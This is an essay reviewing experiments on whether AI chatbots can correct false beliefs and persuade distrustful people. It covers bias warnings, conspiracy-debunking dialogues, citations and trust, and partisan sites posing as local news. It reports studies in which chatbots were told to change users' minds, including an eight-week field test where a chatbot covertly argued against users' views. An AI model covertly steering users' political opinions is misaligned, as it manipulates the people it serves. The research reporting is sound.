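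An explicit accusation may do more damage than a lean that people infer for themselves. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which had instructions to change their minds. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". This warning did not mention a party, but warnings of this kind cut the change in participants' attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%).

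The percentage is less certain than this interval suggests. Conversations without a warning moved people by an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that movement by an average of 2.06 points. These figures imply a reduction of about a quarter instead of a half, probably because the averages weight topics on which people moved a lot or a little differently. Either way, the warning had a clear effect, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice had none.

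The wording of the two messages could explain this. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as a technical flaw that companies were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand raised the possibility that somebody was using the AI to manipulate people. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, telling some participants which way the AI would argue made no further difference. Participants could soon see the direction for themselves, since the AI usually argued against their opinion, so they may have needed to be told only about the suspected motive.

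People may have inferred that He and colleagues' bots leaned politically without concluding that anyone wanted to mislead them. Similarly, a reader can know that a newspaper is conservative and still believe its report of a court ruling. Participants did not need a warning about Grok, because many would already have heard critics accuse Musk of using it to promote his politics.

The subject of the conversation could also matter. Some of DiGiuseppe and Robison's claims mix facts with value judgments. One participant might agree that "trade deficits are bad" because she thinks they reduce national wealth, and another because she cares about factory towns. He and colleagues used headlines about particular recent events, and participants could open the linked reports, so they had less need to trust the bot. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings had a marked effect on four of their six topics and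 almost none on the other two, but the groups were too small to show that the topics truly differed.

However, an AI's apparent party is not always decisive when the topic is a matter of opinion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People felt warmer towards the other party when a chatbot posing as its supporter agreed with them, but this effect had worn off a month later. Participants' own positions did not change detectably, whichever party the chatbot claimed to support, so there was little persuasion for its party to reduce.

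The bots may also have met less distrust because He and colleagues required them to cite fact-checking services. Both bots could cite the same Snopes article, so a participant who disliked a bot's politics could rely on the article instead. This would help less with people who distrust Snopes, as many conservatives do. The requirement applied to both bots throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. A bot that cited only Breitbart or only *Mother Jones* might have had much less success with readers on the other side.

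These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in all these ways at once. DiGiuseppe and Robison's model was also trying to persuade people, while He and colleagues' bots gave a verdict and answered questions. A better test would use the same headlines and answers throughout, and randomly vary whether people read an accusation and whether the answers cite human fact-checkers. If an accusation reduced belief by a quarter even when people could check the claim, the type of topic would no longer explain the difference.

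### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to read or talk to an AI in a single session. He and colleagues paid $4 for about 20 minutes and required people to question the bot before rating a headline again. People's choice of bots and their reluctance to use ChatGPT again after a warning suggest that, without payment or a requirement, many would avoid a chatbot they suspected. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a suspected political side limits an AI's influence.

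AI persuasion can be much weaker in ordinary use than in forced conversations. For the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. Over eight weeks, it quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, as in a typical survey experiment, moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

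The hidden arguments had little effect partly because many people never saw them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and topic suggestions to the app, but 40% had not come across the subject by the end. This is less of a problem for fact-checking, because a person who asks whether a headline is true has already raised the subject. So the tenfold difference is a poor guide to how much weaker fact-checks would be in daily life.

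Regular use might also reduce suspicion. During the four weeks before the hidden arguments began, participants' average trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, though some people who disliked it may have dropped out. But people outside an experiment may hear politicians repeatedly accuse a chatbot of bias over months. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured beliefs a few minutes after a single warning, so their results cannot show whether the effects of such accusations fade or accumulate.

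## Experiments on explanations and conversation

In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a warning of political bias reduced ChatGPT's influence by only 28%, perhaps because participants could judge its arguments for themselves. If so, a distrusted AI should be more persuasive when it explains its judgments.

An explanation can cover how a system reaches its verdicts or why a particular claim is false. The voter's chatbot might tell her that it compares headlines with public records, or that the state's accounts list the flood money under a county road. The first explanation helps only if she believes the company's description of its own product, but she can check the second by opening the accounts.

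### Explanations added to labels

In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explaining how a labelling system works. They asked 1,473 Americans to rate, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels. A second saw "false" labels from a system that combined AI with ratings by ordinary users, and a third saw the same labels with a general explanation of how the system worked. The system was imaginary and never made a mistake.

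Without labels, people rated true headlines 0.27 points higher than false ones. Plain labels widened this gap by 0.14 points, and labels with explanations widened it by 0.22. The explanations seem to have helped, but the analysis left an 11% chance that they added nothing.

The explanation did not make people trust the labels more. It helped conservatives more than liberals, which is encouraging because conservatives tend to distrust fact-checkers more. But Epstein and colleagues compared several traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they did not measure trust before showing the labels, so their result is only weak evidence that explanations especially help distrustful readers.

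An explanation can help people judge news more accurately without increasing their trust in the system. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Seo, Xiong and Lee in which extra detail on a machine-learning warning helped participants spot false news, although the participants said they trusted the system less.

Evidence is mixed on whether more detailed explanations of the claim itself work better. He et al. cite two studies in which more detailed fact-checks did. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan et al. also found detailed corrections more effective, but Martel, Mosleh and Rand found in 2021 that it made little difference whether a correction was simple or in-depth. A few extra sentences may not matter much, especially if they do not address the reader's own reasons for believing the claim.

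### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot can ask for those reasons and answer them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tried this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, summarized each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then had a three-round conversation with the model, whose prompt included their reasons and instructions to change their minds. A control group talked to it about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

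Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Participants in the first experiment showed no detectable return to their old beliefs two months later. The conversations also reduced belief in political theories, including a drop of 10.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 15.7) in belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

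These results surprised many psychologists, who had thought that conspiracy theories met emotional needs that facts could not address. But the experiments did not show that facts were responsible. People might have deferred to a machine they thought neutral, liked its politeness, or given up when faced with so much text. The measurement was also open to doubt. The sentence that participants rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone could have lowered her rating because one piece of evidence was wrong while still believing the theory.

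### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their two studies included 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Study 1 used GPT-4 and compared eight versions of the conversation. Study 2 used GPT-5.2 and compared the standard conversation with a single message and with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

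| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1 (GPT-4)** | | |
| Baseline | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
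| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out participants' own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants gave their first rating before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | AI had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Study 2 (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Baseline | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Single Message | One message tailored to the participant's belief | 11.8 |
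| Control | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In Study 1, only the No Facts version reduced belief clearly less than the standard conversation. The AI still said that the theory was false, but without evidence or reasoning, the effect was about two-thirds smaller. The two changes to the measurement made no detectable difference, so participants were not just conceding details.

Conversation was also largely unnecessary. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. A fact-check on a website could therefore have much of the same effect, as long as it addressed the reader's own reasons.

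However, the No Facts version also changed the model's other tactics. With no evidence to offer, the model told more stories and appealed more to feeling, for example by asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. In one of the analyses of the Study 1 conversations, such appeals were associated with slightly smaller falls in belief. Some of the lost effect may therefore have come from what the model used in place of facts.

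An experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories avoids this problem. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Others read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, and a control group talked to the model about working from home.

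The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. The statement alone therefore reduced belief by only about 4 points, close to the figure for the No Facts conversations. In both experiments, giving reasons accounted for most of the reduction in belief.

About a month later, participants' belief was still well below its starting level, with 80% of the initial drop remaining. But the control group's belief had also fallen, and adjusting for this leaves an estimated 49% of the effect. The conversation also reduced belief less among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall.

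An AI can also change people's beliefs without supplying facts. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot*, the chatbot asked people to reflect on the uncertainties in their own conspiracy beliefs, and they held those beliefs less firmly afterwards. This approach may suit distrustful people better, since they do not have to accept any information from the AI.

People who change their beliefs may not change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), instructions to use information made chatbots relatively better at changing attitudes, but not at getting people to take actions such as signing a petition. Most of the conspiracy believers in Study 2 of *Just the Facts* did not change sides. After the standard conversation, average belief was still 66 out of 100, and only 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended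 below it.

### People who distrust AI

Before describing their theory, participants in three of these experiments rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. *Just the Facts* pools the answers of these 2,594 people. Those one standard deviation below the average trusted AI less than roughly five in six participants did. The conversation still reduced their belief in the theory by 10.7 points (95% interval 8.3 to 13.1), so AI's arguments can persuade people who generally distrust it.

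The effect did grow with trust, though, by 2.1 points for each step up the scale. Costello and colleagues call this increase modest, but over the whole scale it adds up to almost 13 points, about as much as the average effect of the conversation. In their 2024 paper, they estimated a typical fall of 9.8 points for people with minimal trust in AI.

The question was also about AI in general. None of the three experiments measured whether people suspected the chatbot of slanting its answers on the topic they were discussing, as the voter does.

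In the 2024 experiments, people with less trust in institutions changed their minds less. This makes sense because much of the evidence a chatbot can offer comes from institutions. One claim in *Just the Facts*, for example, cited a federal agency's figure for the temperature of steel in the World Trade Center. A participant who thinks the government was behind the attacks has little reason to accept that figure, however well the AI presents it.

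### Who people think they are talking to

If an AI persuades people because it seems neutral, the same arguments should persuade them less when they appear to come from a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" labels.

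The deception only partly worked. In written comments, 45% of people in the expert group clearly thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% compared with 42.7%). Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded the people who had suspected an AI, or when they assumed that everyone who dropped out had not changed their minds.

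Two other experiments found that a human source did better. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans with at least one false or unsupported belief talked to GPT-4o, which the researchers presented as ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow survey respondent. People became less certain of their beliefs in all three groups. Presenting it as an expert had a larger effect than presenting it as a fellow respondent, but presenting it as ChatGPT did not.

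*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. The researchers recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, who discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed humans.

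Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who stayed may have been more trusting in general, which would exaggerate the advantage of the human label, although they resembled the excluded people in age, education and initial belief. Alternatively, people may have grown warier of chatbots or may care more about the source when their own health is involved.

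None of the three experiments found that people were more easily persuaded when they knew the speaker was an AI. This counts against the idea that the conversations work through the machine heuristic. Naming an AI as the source sometimes helped with partisan fact-checks, but there the alternative was often an expert or fact-checker whom partisans already distrusted, whereas few people distrust communication students.

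### How far content outweighs source

The removal experiments support the view that what the AI says matters more than who people think is saying it, but they could reliably detect only large differences. In Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, that meant a drop of at least 6 or 7 points in the AI's effect, more than half the standard effect. A 28% loss, like the one after the bias warning, would have been about 3 points, so the study could easily have missed it.

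The Overt version comes closest to testing suspicion, because participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. It did slightly worse than the standard conversation. The difference could be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a loss of 28%. An AI that openly disagrees about the moon landing is also less worrying than one that secretly works for the other party. So the finding that evidence is necessary doesn't conflict with the finding that accusations of bias do damage.

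Many of the beliefs in these experiments also had little to do with party. According to Ballot and colleagues, the assassination of John F. Kennedy was the most common topic in the 2024 experiments, making up 15% of the conversations. A Republican can change her mind about Kennedy without conceding anything to Democrats. The results on election fraud show that a partisan belief can change too, but they come from a small part of the sample.

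Other evidence on partisan beliefs is mixed. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, the conversation moved Republicans 4.5 points less than Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. *Artificial Influence?*, as its researchers reported in Tech Policy Press, found that conversations made people less certain of most false beliefs, but not of two that Republicans tend to hold, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

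Belief in election rumours was easier to change. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 election. Participants received AI-written rebuttals of rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, then read real articles that made those claims. The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours, and the reduction was still detectable after the election. Rebuttals in article form did about as well as chatbots, but only a tenth of participants read one, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

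Another problem is that these studies included only people who agreed to take part. Most did not know in advance that their study would involve conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out, so the samples were not limited to people who wanted an argument. But the participants were willing to do online surveys for money, and Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had used chatbots before.

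A chatbot that people have to seek out themselves reaches a different audience. *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) examined data from a public website where anyone can discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI, and found that visitors came from the part of the population least associated with such theories. Costello and colleagues themselves doubted in 2024 that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot. Rabb and colleagues add that some believers might think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy, and that its arguments could then strengthen their belief.

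Evidence seems to be the main thing that persuades people who are already talking with an AI and have no specific reason to think it is working against them. The source matters more when they are deciding whether to talk with the AI at all.

### Checking an argument or giving in to detail

A distrustful reader who changes her mind after seeing evidence may have examined it and found it sound, or she may have been given more facts than she could assess and assumed that so much detail must be right. Both reactions would produce the same fall in belief, but only examining the evidence would protect her from a chatbot that was wrong.

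In *Just the Facts*, concise conversations worked at least as well as standard ones, so the amount of text and number of claims do not seem to explain the results. The standard conversations averaged 1,226 words from the AI and 26 factual claims, compared with 588 words and 18 claims in the concise ones. People who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. Many of those who didn't change their minds complained of thin evidence or a biased AI. However, people are often poor judges of what persuaded them.

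But eighteen claims are still far more than most people would check in a few minutes. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the web, and participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes on the conversation. Participants could compare its claims with what they already knew and notice whether it had answered their points. For instance, a person who thinks a waving flag proves the moon landing was fake can see that a rod along the top edge would explain it. But she would have to look elsewhere to find out whether there was a rod, or take the AI's word for it.

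Studies of other AI systems give more reason for caution. Epstein and colleagues cite work by Lai and Tan in which even nonsensical explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's advice. They also cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which an empty reason worked as well as a real one when one person made a small request of another, but only a real reason helped when the request was larger. Someone who cares about a claim may therefore check the explanation more carefully than someone scrolling past a label.

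The 2024 experiments offer a small test of whether people accepted whatever the AI said. About one in 80 participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra drug experiments, and belief among these participants did not fall. But this group was tiny, and the AI's replies may have confirmed that they were right. A proper test has to make the AI argue for false claims.

### What people learn from the conversations

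People who learn to check arguments might get better at judging claims without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested for this improvement in 67 people from the United States and Britain over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, judged them again, and finally judged some new items alone.

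Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer switched in 81% of conversations. These figures make the AI look slightly better than it was, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong.

The improvement did not carry over to new items. Before any help, participants were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be chance. On new items judged straight after talking to the AI, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. They had become worse at recognising fake news but not at recognising real news.

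Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign of dependence on the AI, but no comparison group did the same tasks without the AI, so boredom, tiredness or a harder set of pictures could also have lowered the scores. The study is stronger evidence that people did not gain a skill than that they lost one.

That people didn't gain a lasting skill also doesn't prove they accepted the AI's answers blindly, since someone can follow a good argument about one photograph and learn nothing that helps with the next. The conversations aimed to correct particular judgments, and a chatbot that taught people how to check might do better. In an exploratory analysis, people whose conversations contained more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before they got any help, while those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start were worse. These are only correlations, and more capable participants may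 have led the AI to ask more questions.

So one good conversation about the governor's house would probably not help the voter judge the next headline. She would have to go back to a chatbot she distrusts each time, or find another way to check.

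## Experiments on cited sources and neutral wording

A cited source, such as the state's accounts, could give the voter another way to check the verdict. But the link may reassure her even if she never opens it, and then it doesn't protect her from a wrong verdict.

### Sources from the reader's own side

Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, tested whether it matters whose sources an AI cites. They showed 682 people in the United States fake news that favoured or hurt the participant's political side, followed by an AI's verdict. The verdict cited a source from the participant's side, the opposing side or a third party.

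Citing a source from the participant's own side made the correction more effective when the fake news also favoured that side. In the voter's case, this would mean citing an outlet that usually attacks the governor. Motivated reasoning alone does not predict this result, but the theory of suspected slant does, because such an outlet has no obvious reason to clear the governor. Loyalty to their own side's media may also explain why people accepted the correction. Loyalty should also help when the fake news hurts their side, but people probably doubted those stories already, so a friendly source would have little to add.

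Participants' ratings of the verdict and of the AI depended consistently on which side the fake news favoured, while the cited source mattered only in some combinations. A well-chosen source may therefore correct a belief without much improving the AI's reputation. The chatbot also has nothing suitable to cite if no outlet on the voter's side has reported that the story is false.

In *AI Claims Authority*, Chen, Dai and Mou (2026) compared corrections that gave evidence with corrections that appealed to authority, attributing them to a human, an AI or both. The AI was less credible when it appealed to authority. Telling a voter that experts reject a headline may therefore work less well than showing her the evidence against it.

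### What links do to trust

For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults search answers to nine questions in spring 2024, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Google's AI had written all the answers. Some participants saw them with clickable links and others saw the same text without links. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a seven-point measure of trust.

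Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a very small effect that varied by topic. They clearly raised trust in the answers about inflation, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI, but not in those about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. The experiment may have missed small effects on those topics, but there is little sign that links persuade sceptics to trust answers on the most divisive subjects.

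Links raised trust in AI answers more among some groups that trusted the answers less. The increase was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, and larger among people without degrees than among graduates.

Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when the links are invalid, but they changed only one link per answer, so the test was milder than that conclusion suggests. Links also raised trust in an answer that Google itself had gotten wrong. Its answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

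Some participants saw answers with statements highlighted in orange where Google had found conflicting evidence or none, and sometimes in green where it had found support. Unlike links, this highlighting lowered trust, by 0.16 points on average. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to add links and leave weak claims unmarked.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions each and gave them short answers from GPT-4. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, and others got addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

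Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that one citation raised trust as much as five did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, but participants could tell them apart only by using the mouse, which they did for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. When they checked an answer with random citations, they rated their trust in it at 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). The researchers found the relevant links by searching Google for the finished answer, so even these were not the answer's true sources.

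### How many people open the links

People check sources even less often in ordinary searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their consent. Participants clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after visiting one without (16%). *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, reports higher rates of checking.

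| Setting | Moved the mouse over a source | Opened a source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers on a research website (Ding and colleagues) | 9.8% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT in a user study (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*) | About 22% | About 12% |
| Google's AI summaries in daily life (Chapekis and colleagues) | Not reported | About 1% |

The Google figure is probably too low for fact-checking, because many searches are about unimportant things, and someone who asks whether a damaging headline is true has more reason to look further. But people often don't check even when they think they should. Respondents to the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) considered it important to be able to judge an AI's accuracy, but they did not verify its answers consistently. In the diaries collected for *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), three reflections mentioned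 an intention to verify something, and none described doing it.

An unopened link can still give the voter some reason to believe the verdict, because the threat of checking can deter lies, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model. A newspaper that misreports public accounts risks a complaint from any reader. But a chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so if the voter doesn't open the link, probably nobody will.

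### Links to partisan sites that look like local news

Opening a link helps only if the reader can tell what kind of source it leads to. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. For 7.7% of answers, the text mentioned no source except a partisan site.

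The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but the ranking is rough because each chatbot gave only about 24 answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published much more often during that period, so this gap does not show that the chatbots were biased toward left-leaning sites.

NewsGuard used prompts involving twelve of these sites, so its figures do not show how often chatbots cite them in answers to election questions generally. It also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots. But NPR, the American public radio network, found something similar a month later. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited one network of such sites in 19 answers about competitive House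 races, around half of those NPR tested.

One of the sites was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which described itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that all 16 of its stories were about a single Democratic candidate. A voter who opened the link would have found an article that supported the chatbot's answer, but to judge the article she would also have needed to know who ran the site, which NPR could not find out. Huo notes that Google's products did not promote these sites, so the problem is avoidable.

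### Removing charged language

A distrustful reader may also take offence at the wording before she considers the evidence. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested whether a language model could reduce this reaction. The researchers took ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal news channel MSNBC, choosing those that conservatives had trusted least in a pretest. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, then rewrote them.

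In Study 1, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act". The 176 Republican participants trusted the two versions about equally, with an estimated gain in trust of 0.05 points on a seven-point scale for the milder one (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17). When a separate group of conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the milder one as slightly less biased, so the change was noticeable but too small to matter to someone who saw only one version.

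In Study 2, the model could rephrase whole sentences and was instructed to use a style that suited conservatives. This raised trust among 176 conservatives by 0.37 points (0.26 to 0.48). It also raised trust among 172 liberals, the outlet's usual audience, by 0.16 points. Across both groups, willingness to consider the article's perspective rose by 0.19 points. The gain in trust was about twice as large among people with low trust in the media (0.36 points) as among those with high trust (0.17). Strength of political identity made no detectable difference.

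Feroz and Kunst also had language models play the participants. Each simulated person had the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real participant. The table compares conservatives' reactions with o3-mini's predictions, both on seven-point scales.

| Effect of the rewriting | Real conservatives | Simulated conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Milder words: trust in the headline | +0.05 (could be chance) | +0.27 |
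| Milder words: perceived bias | −0.09 (could be chance) | −0.44 |
| New framing: trust in the headline | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| New framing: perceived bias | −0.34 | −0.96 |

Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also predicted clear benefits from the milder words. All six predicted that the people most attached to their political side would respond most strongly to the reframing, but they did not. Newer models may predict better, but a company that tested its wording only on simulated readers could easily adopt a change that has no benefit for real ones.

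### When softer wording hides the verdict

The rewriting that worked may have worked partly by claiming less. The original headline called Trump's order "a license to discriminate". The reframed version described it as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which reports an opinion without endorsing it. When Feroz and Kunst asked other conservatives to compare the original and reframed headlines, 38.1% of their judgments were that a factual claim had changed, compared with 24.0% for the milder words.

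Feroz and Kunst reply that the benefits remained when they adjusted for people's ratings of how similar each pair of headlines was in meaning. But both versions of a headline received the same similarity score, so the score could not explain a difference between them. A better test would be to check whether the rewrites that changed the meaning most also gained the most trust.

Hedging an opinion headline may do little harm, but a fact-check is supposed to give a verdict. Suppose the voter's chatbot replaces "false" with "critics dispute this", and the gentler wording halves her suspicion of a slant from 50% to 25%. An honest chatbot might use that phrase for about 90% of false headlines and 30% of true ones, since people dispute many true stories, while a slanted one would use it every time. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the headline is false would then reach 33%, hardly more than the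 30% she reached after a blunt verdict, when she suspected the chatbot more. If a calm message halved her suspicion but kept the word "false", her belief would reach 42%.

Feroz and Kunst warn that softer wording could also make people more receptive to misinformation. They did not choose their headlines for accuracy, and they measured trust and willingness to consider a view, not whether anyone changed their mind. A fact-check can use the method more safely by removing insults and moral commentary while leaving the verdict and evidence unchanged. For example, "This is false: the accounts show that the money went to a county road" gives both the verdict and the evidence without charged words.

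## Experiments on endorsement by opponents, mixed panels and institutions

Even a plainly worded verdict with good evidence may not persuade the voter if she distrusts whoever delivers it. Someone else could vouch for it, such as a commentator on her own side or the governor's main rival, who would be speaking against his own interest because the scandal helps him. A panel of voters from both parties could also check the verdict, or several institutions with different leanings could each endorse it.

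If the rival persuades the voter, she may just be following her party, since he is on her side. The governor's supporters see the rival as an opponent. If he reassures them too, they are probably responding to the surprise of hearing this from an opponent, which is the right response under Bayes' rule.

### A Republican denies the "death panels"

In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health reform spread a false rumour that officials would decide whether old or disabled people deserved care. The provision behind the rumour only offered to pay doctors for advising patients about end-of-life care. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested who could correct the rumour. In May 2010, Berinsky gave American adults one of four news stories about it, or no story. Three of the stories included a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, a group for older Americans.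 One of these three added a denial by a Republican senator, and another added a denial by a Democratic congressman. Both politicians had helped draft the provision, so they differed mainly in party.

The table shows the percentage of people who rejected the rumour. Attentive participants are the 55% who passed two checks of whether they were reading the questions.

| Story | All participants | Attentive participants | Attentive participants, a week later |
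|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 57 | 57 |
| Rumour only | 45 | 46 | 43 |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57 | 60 | 51 |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 58 | 69 | 58 |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 54 | 60 | 53 |

The Republican's correction worked best among attentive readers, but its nine-point lead over the Democratic and non-partisan corrections could be due to chance. It had almost no lead over the non-partisan correction in the full sample, and within a week its readers rejected the rumour about as often as people who had seen no story. Berinsky reports that the Republican's denial worked best for supporters of both parties, though these groups were small. If that is right, party loyalty cannot explain why Democrats learned more from a Republican than from one of their own congressmen.

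Such endorsers are also hard to find. Berinsky examined 52 evening news stories that mentioned death panels between 2009 and 2012, and only 10% of them paired the rumour with a correction from a Republican.

### Politicians who vouch for elections and vaccines

*Why the January 6 hearings could be a game changer* (Clayton and Willer, 2022) describes an experiment on more than 2,100 Republican voters. Some read real statements in which Republicans such as George W. Bush and Senator Susan Collins accepted the result of the 2020 election. Others read similar statements by Democrats, and others read nothing about the election. The Republican statements raised the share who called the election legitimate by five percentage points and the share who trusted the electoral process by six.

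People who read these statements also came to think that more Republican politicians accepted the result, so they may have been adjusting to their party's position instead of learning about the vote count. A well-known speaker from the audience's own party does not always persuade people. *Null effects of pro democracy speeches by US Republicans* reports that speeches made after the Capitol riot, including one by the Senate leader Mitch McConnell, had no detectable effect. McConnell spoke about the importance of a peaceful transfer of power, which is a less direct answer to someone who thinks the count was rigged.

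Evidence can persuade readers even when nobody from their own side endorses it. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* tested a course of about 24 short modules that rebutted false fraud claims by both parties. The course raised Republicans' confidence in elections, with a gain of 14.7 points among those who had started below the midpoint of a 100-point scale. That figure is not directly comparable with Clayton and Willer's percentages, and few people would take such a course without being paid.

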